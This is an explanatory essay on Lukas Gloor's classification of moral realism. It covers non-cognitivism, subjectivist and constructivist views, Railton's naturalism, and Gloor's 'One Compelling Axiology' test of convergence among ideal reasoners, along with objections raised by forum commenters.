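# Lukas Gloor's classification of moral realism in "What Is Moral Realism?"

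## What the post is for, and why it sets aside disputes about moral language

Moral realism is, broadly, the view that some moral claims are true because they correctly describe moral facts. A moral claim is a statement such as "Murder is wrong" or "Nigel ought to keep his promise". Moral anti-realists deny this view, though exactly what they deny depends on which version of realism they have in mind. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which asks what moral claims assert and whether those assertions are ever true. Normative ethics asks which acts are wrong and which outcomes are good, and a person can have firm opinions on those questions without having any on metaethics. Philosophers use "moral realism" for views that have rather little in common, so an argument against one may not apply to another.

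Lukas Gloor's essay "What Is Moral Realism?" sorts versions of moral realism by what each would change in practice if it were true. Gloor writes for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In January 2018, Gloor published *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, on what to work on if preventing very bad futures matters most. The essay on realism appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 May 2018, with funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.

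The Center's page for Gloor's *Sequence on moral anti-realism* (2020) gives a different date, 24 June 2020, which cannot be right for the first post because the post's bibliography cites an unpublished paper that Gloor retrieved in May 2018. The year after the first post, in *A sequence on moral anti-realism and its implications*, Gloor mentioned "about five half-finished drafts" and doubted whether to write the rest. Gloor reworked the first post's endnotes in July 2020, and the current text is dated 20 January 2022. By April 2022 the sequence ran to nine posts, which Gloor introduced and summarised in *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022). The first post still ends with a promise that the next one will deal with irreducible normativity, as in the 2019 plan, although that post ended up third.

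Gloor's essay aims to give a quick overview of metaethics and the versions of moral realism, explain why many of those versions matter only modestly to ethical practice, and outline what Gloor calls "moral realism worthy of the name". The phrase covers the versions that would matter most to people's lives, and to effective altruism, if they were correct. Gloor identifies two such versions. The first, One Compelling Axiology, is the view that ideal reasoners would agree on a single, specific account of doing good for others. The second, irreducible normativity, is the view that there are facts about what we have reason to do that nobody can restate in non-normative terms.

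The arguments against those two come later in the sequence. Gloor does not claim that every version of realism in the academic literature is mistaken. His list is limited to views he thinks deserve discussion. It leaves out a view if nobody would act differently on learning that it was true, even if the view is true and every textbook counts it as realism.

### Whether moral claims can be true at all

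A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "Nyx is a black cat" is truth-apt, while "Shut the door!" is not. Cognitivists hold that moral claims are truth-apt, and non-cognitivists hold that they are not, whatever their grammar suggests. Expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, hold that a person who says "Murder is wrong" is voicing disapproval of murder. Gloor compares the remark to "Ouch!" from someone who has just hit themselves with a hammer, which it would be odd to call false.

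The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, last revised in July 2026) traces much of the appeal of non-cognitivism to motivation. If somebody calls a thing good but has no inclination to favour it, listeners suspect that the speaker is insincere or does not understand the word. They would have no such suspicion if the speaker had called it green. Non-cognitivists explain the difference by saying that moral claims express desires or commitments, which move people to act, while beliefs alone do not. Some realists reply that claims about pain are also tied to motivation. A person who said that an experience would be painful, but had no inclination to avoid it, would be just as puzzling, yet "this will be painful" is plainly a claim that can be true or false.

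Gloor thinks non-cognitivists have "a great deal of explaining to do" on other grounds. If moral claims only expressed feelings, as "ouch" does, it would be strange for people to apply logic to them, to talk about moral beliefs and moral knowledge, and to devote a whole branch of philosophy to finding out which moral claims are true.

Error theorists are also anti-realists, but unlike non-cognitivists, they agree with realists that people who make moral claims are trying to report facts. They therefore accept that moral claims are truth-apt (capable of being true or false), but they think all of them are false, while realists think some are true. The encyclopedia compares moral claims to claims about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off but that doesn't exist. The error theorist's thesis that "all first-order moral claims are false" doesn't imply its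 own falsity, because it is a claim about moral claims and not a first-order moral claim itself.

Nobody can consistently hold both anti-realist views about the same claims, because a claim that doesn't try to report facts can't be mistaken for lack of them. But the encyclopedia also grants that each view is almost surely right about how some people talk. If so, the question "What do moral claims mean?" may have no single answer.

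### Two definitions of realism

Gloor begins with a definition meant to fit realism about any subject, taken from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Essays on Moral Realism* (1988). For Sayre-McCord, being a realist about a set of claims requires "nothing more" than accepting that the claims, literally construed, are true or false, and that some of them are true.

Two people can both pass this test and agree on little else. Gloor imagines one realist for whom "X is wrong" means "X reduces net happiness", and another for whom it refers to an irreducible property of wrongness. Both think that some such claims are true. If they learned that a policy reduces net happiness, the first would conclude that it is wrong, but the second would still have to decide whether it has that irreducible property.

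Gloor separates the linguistic debate about what competent speakers mean by moral claims from the substantive debate about whether such claims, properly interpreted, are ever true. Sayre-McCord's definition of moral realism covers both, so a person's answer to "Are you a moral realist?" can depend on their view about language.

Gloor takes a substantive definition of moral realism from Stephen Finlay's "Four Faces of Moral Realism" (2007). Finlay's "ontological" moral realism concerns truth-makers, the things in the world that make moral claims true. These may be entities such as reasons and obligations, relations such as justification, or properties such as goodness and virtue. Gloor adds that they must exist independently of anyone's beliefs, a condition missing from Sayre-McCord's two theses. This condition has become common in informal debate. For example, *Morality is Objective*, a later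 post on the same forum, defines moral realism as the idea that there are some "stance independent" moral truths.

Finlay's definition leaves open which facts make moral claims true. They could be facts about pleasure and suffering or abstract facts about reasons for action. The definition uses "ontological" in a weak sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit called his own position "Non-Ontological Cognitivism" because he held that moral claims can be objectively true without any moral entities existing. Gloor notes that Finlay's definition still includes Parfit's position, since it counts reasons as abstract entities.

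Gloor presents this definition as independent of any debate about how to interpret moral language. That seems slightly too strong, because in Finlay's wording moral claims still describe moral facts, and non-cognitivists dispute that people who make moral claims are describing anything. But the definition does shift attention from moral sentences to what would have to exist for them to be true.

### The first views to go

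The easiest positions to exclude are those that count as realist only because of a thin theory of truth. An expressivist can say that murdering innocent children for fun is wrong. According to minimalists about truth, calling a claim true only asserts it again, so the expressivist can add "and that is true", and then "it is a fact", without gaining any new belief in moral facts. This person now seems to be a realist by the letter of Sayre-McCord's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case as a worry that minimalism makes realism too easy, and Gloor quotes the passage in an endnote. Pragmatism can produce a similar result if moral claims count as true whenever they come out of what Finlay calls "correct processes for solving practical problems".

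Gloor spends little time on expressivism or minimalist realism, because few people explicitly defend minimalist realism and accepting it would change how we speak but not how we act. This seems right, since someone who converted from expressivism to minimalist realism would gain no new reason to do anything.

Gloor then goes further and sets aside questions about moral language altogether. Gloor argues that some ardent moral realists explicitly give no credence to a non-cognitivist reading of their own words. Even if they use moral language untypically, they have still made an intelligible claim about the world, and a survey of how everyone else uses moral language cannot refute it. Guy Kahane argues at length in "Must Metaethical Realism Make a Semantic Claim?" (2013) that realism can be defensible even if it does not match ordinary moral discourse. Gloor does concede that if nobody took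 strong realism seriously, that might be a sign of obvious flaws in it.

Gloor makes much of his case by analogy. He imagines a discussion of theology in which philosophers keep interpreting the Bible. One points out that within the story Noah was a man. Another suggests that the authors were telling parables and never meant to say anything true or false. Gloor impatiently thinks that the major question is surely whether there is a God or a life after death, and that interpreting texts can wait.

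Gloor also objects more generally to conceptual analysis, the method of settling what a thing is by examining how people use the word for it. People may not share one typical set of intuitions about moral words. Ordinary usage may be too loose to settle the hard cases, since most speakers have no training in moral philosophy. And even if nearly everybody used the words alike, they might not be using them in the most useful way. Gloor quotes David Chalmers, who advises philosophers to stop asking "What is X?" and instead decide what role they want X to play, then look for whatever can play it. Gloor applies this advice in his classification by requiring that moral realism make a difference to how people live and excluding the candidates that cannot.

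Luke Muehlhauser had treated moral words similarly in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, which starts from the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain. Once people distinguish the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. In a comment, Gloor praises this approach for allowing more than one moral framework to be useful at once. He adds that an objective moral reality might still exist and matter even if all ordinary moral talk turned out to be about the speaker's own desires.

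### Two objections from the comments

One commenter doubted that the study of ordinary meaning can be set aside so easily, and recommended the philosopher Don Loeb's paper "Moral Incoherentism: How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of a Semantic Hat". According to *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014), a commentary on the paper, Loeb argues that whether any standard metaethical view is acceptable depends crucially on empirical research into what ordinary people think and say when they use moral terms. He also argues that the evidence might favour moral incoherentism, a position philosophers have overlooked, on which moral talk is too confused to be about any one thing. The commentary describes a possible "semantic and cognitive cacophony", as likely to occur within one person's thinking as between two people.

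The argument is that to ask whether moral facts exist, we need to know what would count as one, and we learn that from what people mean by their moral words. If research showed that people are committed both to morality being objective and to its not being objective, nothing could fit everything they mean. Realism would then fail without anyone having to investigate whether the world contains moral facts.

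Gloor agrees that if moral discourse is about *a*, *b* and *c*, and philosophers then argue for realism about *q*, they may have shown something, but "it's certainly not moral realism". Gloor also agrees that it looks quite bad for moral realism if the discourse is about mutually incompatible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the commenter. It says that realists and anti-realists have to be arguing over a shared set of claims that all of them recognise as moral, and that to show that some other claims are true is "to change the subject". It also concedes that nobody has found it easy to say which claims belong to the shared set.

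The concession matters less than it might seem, because Gloor's test doesn't depend on the name. Suppose the confusion Loeb describes is real, but there are also irreducible facts about what each of us has reason to do. "Moral realism" might be the wrong name for believing in those facts, but anyone who learned of them would still have cause to reconsider their life, which is all Gloor's criterion requires. Gloor says much the same in reply to a different reader, writing that "moral realism" is just a label and that clarity about the topic matters more than the choice of label.

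Setting aside disputes about moral language weakens the conclusion of the sequence. If ordinary moral talk is about something other than the two views Gloor keeps, then refuting both of them would not by itself refute moral realism. Gloor still needs to explain why these two views deserve the name, because the claim that they would matter most only gives a reason to care about them. Questions about language also can't be set aside permanently. Phrases like "good for others" come from ordinary speech, and if speakers mean incompatible things by them, a theory that uses them has the same problem.

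Another commenter objected to the Bible analogy, seeing little reason to take the metaphysics of scripture so seriously when there is little hope of progress on it. The commenter suggested that the Bible's writers may have had something more mundane in mind, rules that help a society hold together, and brought in God so that people would respect them. In that case, it is valuable to ask what the writers meant, and debating God's existence is a distraction.

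Gloor replied that a year at a Christian private school in Texas, where creationism was part of biology class, had left a strong sense that the metaphysical questions are extremely important. Gloor allowed that someone who had only met the religion of an average person in Zurich might consider a literal reading of religious claims a strawman. The commenter had spent a year among Baptists at a high school in Tennessee and had come away with the opposite impression, that believers there had no real interest in whether God exists because they needed the matter settled to go on with their normal lives.

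Neither year of school settles much. The commenter suspects that people hold religious beliefs for social reasons, but those beliefs could still be true. Some philosophers make a similar argument in metaethics, holding that moral thought evolved to promote cooperation and not to track moral facts. Realists reply that some of our moral beliefs might be true even if evolution shaped them. The commenter's point about priorities is stronger, since people can work out which rules help them live together without first answering the question about God.

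Gloor accepts the moral counterpart of this. The advice to put off questions of meaning does not extend to normative ethics, where people can make progress while remaining agnostic about realism. He even suggests that settling one's views in normative ethics might be slightly more important than settling whether realism is true.

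## Views that tie morality to desires, and why Gloor finds them too weak to count as realism

After setting aside questions about language, Gloor sorts the remaining views by how far moral facts depend on what people want. All of these views are objective in the sense that they concern facts, which stay the same whoever investigates them. It is a fact that Nigel has a headache, for example, even though the headache exists only in his mind. Gloor's three degrees of objectivity instead concern whether the moral facts would change if your own desires changed.

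Subjectivists hold that facts about one's own desires, preferences or goals make moral claims true. Intersubjectivists also include other people's desires, for example by asking what everyone would agree to. Objectivists hold that morality is the same for everyone and independent of personal desires. (Ayn Rand also called her philosophy Objectivism, but she based morality on self-interest, so Gloor classes it as subjectivist.) At least some people have the intuition that morality binds everyone, and Gloor thinks that arguably only objectivism fits it.

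Objectivists can still care about desires. A preference utilitarian thinks the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, and Gloor counts this as objectivism because your own desires are at most "one out of thousands". Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, uses the same three labels but sorts views by asking what would have to be the case for a moral claim to be true. A view is subjectivist if the answer has to mention an individual's state of mind, intersubjectivist if it has to mention a group's conventions or practices, and objectivist if it needn't mention people at all. By this test a preference utilitarian is a subjectivist about value. Gloor's claims about subjectivism therefore apply only to the narrower view about one's *own* desires.

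### What people would want, and what they would agree to

The crudest form of subjectivism holds that anything you want is good for you. This is hard to believe when people want something only because they have their facts wrong. Michael Smith's version corrects for this by holding that what is good for a person is what they would desire if they had perfect information and were perfectly rational. Smith also thinks that moral claims can be true only if all rational people would converge on a common set of desires with a distinctly moral content.

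Richard Joyce largely accepts this as an account of what people have reason to do, but he doubts the convergence. We arrive at a person's ideal desires by correcting their actual ones, and people's actual desires are too diverse for correction to make them all converge. A man who wants military glory and a neighbour who wants to be left alone with her roses could each lose every false belief and inconsistency and still want what they wanted before. Finlay, whose summary Gloor quotes, finds the objection reasonable. Learning more does sometimes make people's desires more alike, so the objection isn't a proof, but Smith needs *all* rational people to end up with the same ideal desires.

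Gloor is still sympathetic to appeals to idealised desires. He notes that similar ideas are prominent on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and he plans to use them as an anti-realist. He suggests that if ordinary moral talk aims at objective facts and there are none, people could talk about their considered desires instead and "salvage something useful from the debris".

Gloor's example of intersubjectivism is metaethical constructivism, the view that morality is about how rational people would agree, under idealised conditions, that everyone should act. Some constructivists imagine a social contract, while others use Kant's test of whether you could want everybody to act on your principle. Philosophers call the conditions for the agreement a constructive function. This function may restrict how people pursue their ends, but it doesn't give them any end beyond their desires, so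 Gloor doesn't count the view as objectivist.

Gloor thinks Kantian constructivism might still matter a good deal in practice, because it parallels non-causal decision theories. According to causal decision theory, people should choose the act that causes the best results. Under non-causal theories, what a choice indicates about the choices of similar reasoners also counts. Suppose two people who think alike must decide separately whether to cooperate. Neither can influence the other, but each can expect the other to decide the same way, so each may serve their own goals best by cooperating. Kantians reach a similar result by acting as though all other rational people will choose the same decision procedure. Gloor doesn't claim that Kant had this in mind. He thinks it's an open question whether one constructive function is uniquely compelling. If one is, morality could be "rationally binding"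 even on people who care only about their own aims.

But constructivism doesn't address what anyone should want. An agreement among rational agents may leave out animals, for instance. Peter Carruthers has argued on such grounds that animals have no rights, though Christine Korsgaard, also a constructivist, argues that they do. Gloor thinks people who talk about morality often have in mind care or unconditional altruism, which doesn't depend on a contract, so constructivism may be more a theory of rationality than of morality. One commenter who leaned towards intersubjectivism raised a related problem. They found no adequate constructivist answer to why they should act on the rules that impartial, rational people would advocate, rather than worry only about harm to themselves and a few close friends.

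### Whether these views count as realism

Gloor remarks that his two examples would plausibly count as "not realist" on Sayre-McCord's definition, which requires only that some moral claims, literally construed, be true. But much of Sayre-McCord's text suggests that they would count as realist. Claims about pain are about somebody's mind, and claims about what is legal are about a society's practices, yet one can be a realist about pain or the law. "Realism is not solely the prerogative of objectivists," Sayre-McCord writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral anti-realism gives another reason not to require that moral facts be independent of minds. Whether an act is wrong usually depends on things like the agent's intentions or the pain that follows, so a strict requirement could make anti-realism trivially true.

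Sayre-McCord concludes that subjectivism and intersubjectivism are "usually anti-realist positions in ethics", because most versions get the meaning of moral claims badly wrong. If "X is good" meant "X is good for me", two people who both called X good would each be talking about their own desires, not agreeing about anything. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict equated morality with the habits a society approves of, which makes it hard to see how anyone could object morally to those habits. Sayre-McCord thinks that such proposals, read charitably, offer a new language to replace the old one, and only someone who had already given up on moral claims as they stand would want a replacement. Gloor's idea of salvaging something from the debris is one such proposal.

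So Gloor's remark is right about the simple versions, and Sayre-McCord leaves room for more sophisticated ones. But it is right only because of what moral words mean, the sort of question Gloor wanted to set aside. If most speakers meant "good according to my desires" by "good", subjectivism would count as realism under this definition, even if nothing else about the world were different.

Gloor doesn't need the remark. He says that he treats subjectivism as anti-realism "not because this is the obvious way of categorizing it" but to keep the word "realism" for the most consequential views, so he is open about choosing a label. This is a little hard to reconcile with his treatment of constructivism. He thinks constructivism might change what people have reason to do, so it seems to qualify by that standard. He would perhaps exclude it for a separate reason, that it concerns rationality more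 than morality.

### Moore's open question

Objectivists disagree about whether moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about pleasure or fulfilled desires. Moral naturalists hold that they are, and non-naturalists deny it. Naturalists can more easily fit morality into the rest of what we know about the world. Their best-known problem is G. E. Moore's Open Question Argument. "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is a sensible question, whereas "John is an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" is not, because "bachelor" just means "unmarried man". So "good" can't mean "pleasant", and Moore thought the same test would rule out any other definition. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that can't be analysed or perceived with the senses.

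One commenter replied that different words can refer to the same thing without being synonyms. People can meaningfully ask whether water is H2O, and the answer is yes. In the same way, goodness might be pleasure even though "Is pleasure good?" is a meaningful question. The commenter added that "the good" might be a large set, in which case asking whether some pleasant thing is good means asking whether it belongs to that set.

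An endnote in Gloor's post rejects the first of these replies. Gloor believes, as some philosophers do, that two concepts are synonymous if they apply to the same things in every possible world. But on a common philosophical view, water is H2O in every possible world, so Gloor would have to call "water" and "H2O" synonyms. Yet people could sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists found out. So if Gloor is right about synonyms, an open question doesn't prove that two words differ in meaning, and Moore's test fails. If he is wrong, the commenter's reply stands. Either way, Moore's objection to naturalism is weaker than Gloor suggests, though naturalists still need to explain how anyone could discover that goodness is pleasure, as chemists discovered what water is made of.

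Cornell realists avoid the problem differently. They hold that moral facts are natural facts that cannot be reduced to other natural facts, so they offer no definition for Moore to question. Gloor compares this position to realism about the stock market, which is nothing over and above the physical world but is hard to define in physical terms. He argues that it doesn't matter whether we call ourselves "realists" about the stock market, and he does not see how this kind of moral realism would be relevant to our lives either, except perhaps by making people doubt reductionism in general.

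Gloor's comparison with the market shows less than he wants. Whether the market has fallen matters a lot to someone about to retire, even though calling yourself a realist about the market changes nothing. Similarly, if Cornell realists are right, there are moral facts to find out, and how much they matter will depend on what they are.

### Foot on injury and justice

Philippa Foot's "Moral Beliefs" (1958) is Gloor's first example of naturalism. Foot was arguing against non-cognitivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she held that public criteria govern moral words, so a speaker can't stipulate what they apply to. If "good" only expressed a favourable attitude, nothing would stop a "moral eccentric" from saying that a good man is one who claps his hands at random.

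Foot compares "good" with "injury". People can't decide for themselves what counts as an injury, yet everyone has reason to avoid being injured, because hands and eyes are used in so many activities that anyone who wants anything has reason to want the use of them. The word "injury" therefore guides action without depending on the speaker's attitudes. Foot thinks the same is true of virtues such as prudence, temperance and courage, which help people whatever they are trying to do.

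Justice is harder to fit into Foot's account, since being just can be bad for the just person. She acknowledges that her account makes justice a virtue only if it benefits the person who has it. Gloor points out that anyone who values justice might then doubt that Foot has captured what is good, and might prefer to seek justice for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* record that Foot later thought her early views were weak on this point, because a just person must be ready to act against their own interests. They also record Gavin Lawrence's defence that the early Foot claimed only that justice contributes to our self-interest in general, not in every case. This makes her position more consistent, but it won't satisfy people who want justice for the sake of others.

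### Railton's two steps

Gloor spends more time on Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), which begins with an account of what is good for one person and then extends that account to everybody. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, here plenty of clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself doesn't settle Lonnie's good, because their needs may differ; Lonnie-Plus, for instance, has no use for more information.

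Railton then defines moral rightness as what is rational, assuming full information, from a "social point of view" that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone potentially affected.

Railton calls this realism because he thinks these facts explain things whether or not anyone believes in them. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better the next day, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without ever learning why they help. Railton thinks societies can learn in a similar way. A social order that discounts a group's interests creates a potential for unrest, even if everyone believes the order is just, and pressure from the group can push moral norms towards counting its interests. His examples include the movements for voting rights and collective bargaining. He doesn't claim that progress is steady, noting that plantation slavery arose late in history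 and lasted for hundreds of years, and he calls his own historical accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded".

Railton grants that people can still ask whether something that fits his definitions is really good. Moore's argument relies on such questions, but it has little force against Railton's definitions because they are "reforming", meaning that they recommend a way of using the words. Railton thinks we should judge them by how well they work in a theory.

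Railton also accepts that people's reasons for acting depend on their ends. He borrows David Hume's example of a knave who agrees that his conduct is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice but doesn't care about it. Gloor concludes that Railton has an axiology, a theory of what is good or bad, but doesn't believe in objective moral obligations.

The second half of that is wrong. Railton says it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if generosity served none of his ends. He compares this to logic, where someone with two contradictory beliefs about long-forgotten acquaintances ought not to hold both, but may have no good reason to spend time looking for the mistake. Railton thinks the knave has obligations too, but denies that they give the knave a reason to act. This correction changes little for Gloor's purposes, since an obligation that gives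 you no reason to act makes no practical difference to you.

### What Railton leaves open

Gloor objects that Railton's view is under-defined because it leaves several defensible answers to some moral questions and nothing to make one of them correct. People could fill in "desires given full information" and "impartial perspective" in different ways, and Gloor thinks the theory doesn't easily extend to population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. He doesn't hold the lack of binding obligations against Railton, since he would be happy to call an axiology on its own "moral realism" if exactly one were correct.

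The following example, which is neither Gloor's nor Railton's, shows the difficulty. Ten people have a welfare of 10 each, and we could add twenty people with a welfare of 3 each. The added people would have lives worth living, and the original ten would be unaffected. The question is whether we should add the twenty.

| Impartial standard | Without the twenty | With the twenty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
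| Total welfare | 100 | 160 | Better to add them |
| Average welfare | 10 | about 5.3 | Worse to add them |
| Welfare of those who exist either way | 10 each | 10 each | Neither better nor worse |

Each standard has some claim to be impartial because it treats everyone it counts alike, though critics of the last one would say it counts too few people. Railton's formula doesn't settle which one to use. He describes his theory as "consequentialist, aggregative, and maximizing", but that fits maximising an average as well as a total. He weighs one person's interests against another's by asking which would matter more to me if I were in each person's place. That helps when both people exist, but not when we are deciding whether to create one of them.

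Gloor overstates how much Railton leaves open. He quotes Railton's remark that equating rightness with social rationality should be compatible with many moral theories, and infers that Railton sees this vagueness as an advantage. But Railton immediately chooses one conception of rationality and says he is defending "a particular substantive moral theory".

Still, Railton admits that we can't know in advance how determinately anyone can assess moral judgments. His historical evidence, he says, is also too coarse to decide between close rivals, such as a theory on which only maximising people's good matters and one on which its distribution matters too. Even Lonnie-Plus might not have definite wants. Railton suggests that Lonnie-Plus would have them if the order in which people learn things doesn't affect what they end up wanting, but he calls that "a big 'if'".

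One commenter thought Gloor's standard for realism was too demanding. Two people can agree that "What percentage of Americans are allergic to bees?" has a correct answer before either has looked it up. Similarly, the commenter argued, the fact that we don't yet know which account of well-being or impartiality is correct shouldn't count against moral realism. The commenter also saw a practical danger, since people who think a question has no answer may not bother to look for one.

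Gloor replied that realists don't have to propose a particular moral theory, but that if they don't, it is hard to see how they could know that there is a single correct one. He wasn't sure that Railton expects there to be one. This seems a fair reply to a confident realist, though it doesn't show that there is no correct theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the commenter by noting that disagreement alone doesn't threaten realism, since people disagree in virtually every field, including those where nobody doubts that there are facts.

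The population example suggests a better answer to the commenter. We know roughly what we are counting when we ask about bee allergies and lack only the number, but in the population case we already have all the numbers and lack a standard for judging them, so there is nothing to look up. Someone may yet find an argument that settles which standard to use, but we can't assume that such an argument exists just because the question is grammatical.

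Gloor told the commenter that people are welcome to use "moral realism" for views that leave many moral questions without an answer, and that "in that sense, I would be a 'realist'". His view is therefore closer to Railton's than it would seem from the labels. He grants that Railton has described at least one defensible notion of what is good for everyone, and that some rival notions are obviously false. In 2022 Gloor summed up his position as "Morality is 'real' but under-defined". He rejects the label "nihilism" because under-definedness doesn't mean that anything goes.

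Gloor claims only that people who already care about effective altruism would apparently have no reason to act differently if they learned that Railton was right. Those people want to do good for others impartially, and Railton tells them that this is a reasonable thing to want, which they already believed. Gloor accepts that Railton's view would change a moral relativist's outlook in "very action-guiding ways", but he replies that relativists are rare, and that it would be uncharitable to define anti-realism so that it is obviously false. This is a sensible way to choose topics for an audience of effective altruists, but it is an odd general test of what counts as realism, because the result depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

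## One Compelling Axiology: realism as agreement among ideal reasoners

Gloor complained that Railton's theory leaves too many questions open. He calls a theory that would answer almost all of them One Compelling Axiology. It would combine complete theories of what is good or bad for someone and of what it means to do good for others impartially.

The theory would have to say what makes a life go well. Gloor leaves open whether the answer is pleasant experiences, satisfied desires, a list of goods such as friendship, love and exploration, or something nobody has thought of yet. But it has to be a compelling account of what is best for someone, not just a defensible way to use those words.

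Impartiality raises even more questions. The theory would have to specify which beings count and how much, and whether some computations, such as simulated minds, count too. It would have to settle population ethics, including whether to add the twenty people in the earlier example. It would also have to work in an infinite universe, where simple addition fails. If there are already infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, relieving one person's misery changes neither total, yet almost everyone thinks it makes things better. On each question, the theory would need compelling reasons to prefer one view to its plausible rivals.

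### The test and its conditions

Gloor proposes a loose test that nobody can run with present technology. In it, everyone inclined to philosophy reflects under ideal conditions. For realism to hold, they would have to find the search for One Compelling Axiology precise enough to make up their minds about it, instead of rejecting the question, and reach largely the same conclusions. If they agreed almost unanimously on a highly specific view, Gloor would count strong moral realism as true. Unanimity alone isn't enough, because realism in Gloor's sense would fail if everyone agreed that "good for others" is too vague to have one best interpretation.

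The ideal reasoners would have all their needs met and the world's best library. They could argue with today's philosophers and with revived versions of the great moral philosophers of the past. An artificial superintelligence would charitably and passively answer any well-posed question. Life extension would give them more time, drugs would help them think better and faster, and mind-altering technology would let them experience different moral intuitions. Some mechanism would gently break up unhealthy group dynamics, such as one charismatic person having too much influence, and prevent unintended changes to people's goals. Anyone could choose to reflect alone.

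Several of these conditions require judgment. Someone has to decide when influence becomes unhealthy, and a person who has tried out new intuitions may disagree with their former self about which changes were intended. The AI adviser is especially worrying because people who all consult it might agree only because of its influence, which is presumably why Gloor makes it passive. When he later describes a good setting for reflection, he wants the adviser to be value-neutral but grants that it can't be entirely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some method.

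Gloor admits that no notion of ideal conditions is uniquely correct. If different plausible set-ups led to radically different results, he would count that as another way for One Compelling Axiology to fail. This seems right, though it makes the test even harder to pass, since people would have to agree across set-ups as well as within each one.

### Why agreement would matter, and why Gloor doubts it

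Gloor cares about agreement among ideal reasoners for a practical reason. Suppose you want to do good for others, and you learn that the best-informed people all end up with the same account of how to do it, whatever they believed at the start. You would then have little reason to trust your current opinions over those of someone whose intuitions you find bizarre. Gloor doesn't define "moral" as whatever ideal reasoners would agree on. That would be circular, because they are supposed to agree on what is moral.

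Gloor thinks it is legitimate to follow your own idea of doing good, regardless of what other people would conclude, when they are asking a different question. If one person associates morality with excitement and another with seriousness, they may just have different things in mind. But in his scenario everyone agrees on the question, and even the people who approach life's big questions much as you do reach the common answer, so it would be strange to think their agreement irrelevant.

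Gloor doesn't expect ideal reasoners to agree on one axiology. Several theories of well-being and several notions of impartiality are coherent and appeal strongly to some people, but they contradict one another. People may start too far apart to reach agreement, which is similar to Joyce's doubt about Smith's view.

*Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (Gloor, 2022), the sixth post in the sequence, adds an argument about method. A realist might compare today's moral philosophers to the early chemists, who could see the blurry outlines of something real. Gloor replies that chemists and mathematicians have accepted ways of deciding what counts as knowledge in their fields, and moral philosophers don't. He imagines a caveperson with the vague idea of "counting and things related to it". Nothing the caveperson thought would settle whether that idea included imaginary numbers or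 set theory, so the question has no answer. Similarly, there may be nothing more to morality than its blurry outlines.

The caveperson is a less helpful example than Gloor thinks. The caveperson's idea was vague, but later people developed it into a subject with a great deal of agreement, so people could still come to agree about a concept that is vague today. The utilitarians are better evidence for Gloor, because they share most of their assumptions and still disagree about well-being and population ethics.

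Parfit was more hopeful. In 1984 he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and it was "not irrational to have high hopes" of agreement. He later argued that utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists are climbing the same mountain by different routes. Gloor agrees that realists have to make their case through convergence, and he sees some truth in the mountain image. But he doesn't think the convergence goes far enough to answer the questions that divide effective altruists.

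### What agreement would establish

One commenter objected that convergence would give us only empirical facts. If all ideal reasoners would adopt some principle, we can predict what a philosopher or a superintelligent AI would come to believe. But it doesn't follow that the principle is a moral fact just because everyone would find it compelling.

Gloor answered that moral facts are still what Railton says they are, facts about what is good for everyone from an impartial perspective. He added only that there may be no such facts if that description leaves too much undetermined. On this reading, agreement among reasoners is evidence that Railton's question has an answer, but moral facts don't consist of that agreement, just as temperature doesn't consist of agreement among thermometers. This answers the objection, except for people who reject Railton's naturalism altogether.

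But Gloor doesn't always stick to this reading. He told another commenter that he can't understand what it would mean for a moral claim to be true if everyone could be wrong about it even under ideal conditions. This makes convergence more like a requirement for moral truth than a sign of it. Treating convergence as a sign is easier to defend and is enough for his test.

That other commenter thought realism should be about the "territory", not people's maps of it. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who wrote *Morality is Objective*, similarly calls something stance independent if it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels about it. The commenter believed that morality has a physical foundation, linked to conscious experience, that scientists haven't discovered yet. Until they do, the commenter thought, even ideal experts might disagree, because a lack of evidence leaves room for personal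 taste. The commenter thought Gloor's test amounted to answering "realistically, nothing" to the question of what would change his mind.

Gloor argues that if morality were part of the territory, that should cause ideal reasoners to agree about it, as they would in physics. He finds it surprisingly difficult to say what it would mean for morality to be part of the territory, and he calls this test his best effort. He also asks how someone who doesn't know what the moral reality is can be confident that there is one. One commenter's reason is roughly that if nothing in the territory is relevant to morality, then experience isn't real either and nothing matters, so we can ignore that possibility. Gloor responds that this is a wager, which might justify acting as though realism is true but doesn't make realism more likely.

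I think Gloor is right that missing discoveries aren't a problem for his test, since his reasoners can consult a superintelligence and take as much time as they need. But the commenter is right that nobody can run the test, and Gloor accepts that it sets "a super high bar". In practice, he would take it as strong evidence for realism if the best reasoners among effective altruists tended to converge under conditions much better than today's. Until then, his anti-realism is a forecast based on how people disagree now.

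In an endnote to the sixth post, Gloor raises three doubts about arguments from convergence. One is that "sophisticated reasoners" and "ideal conditions" are under-defined, so subtle differences in how we specify them might change the outcome. He replies that we can imagine a convergence that doesn't depend on these details, and that naturalist realism would be true at least in that case.

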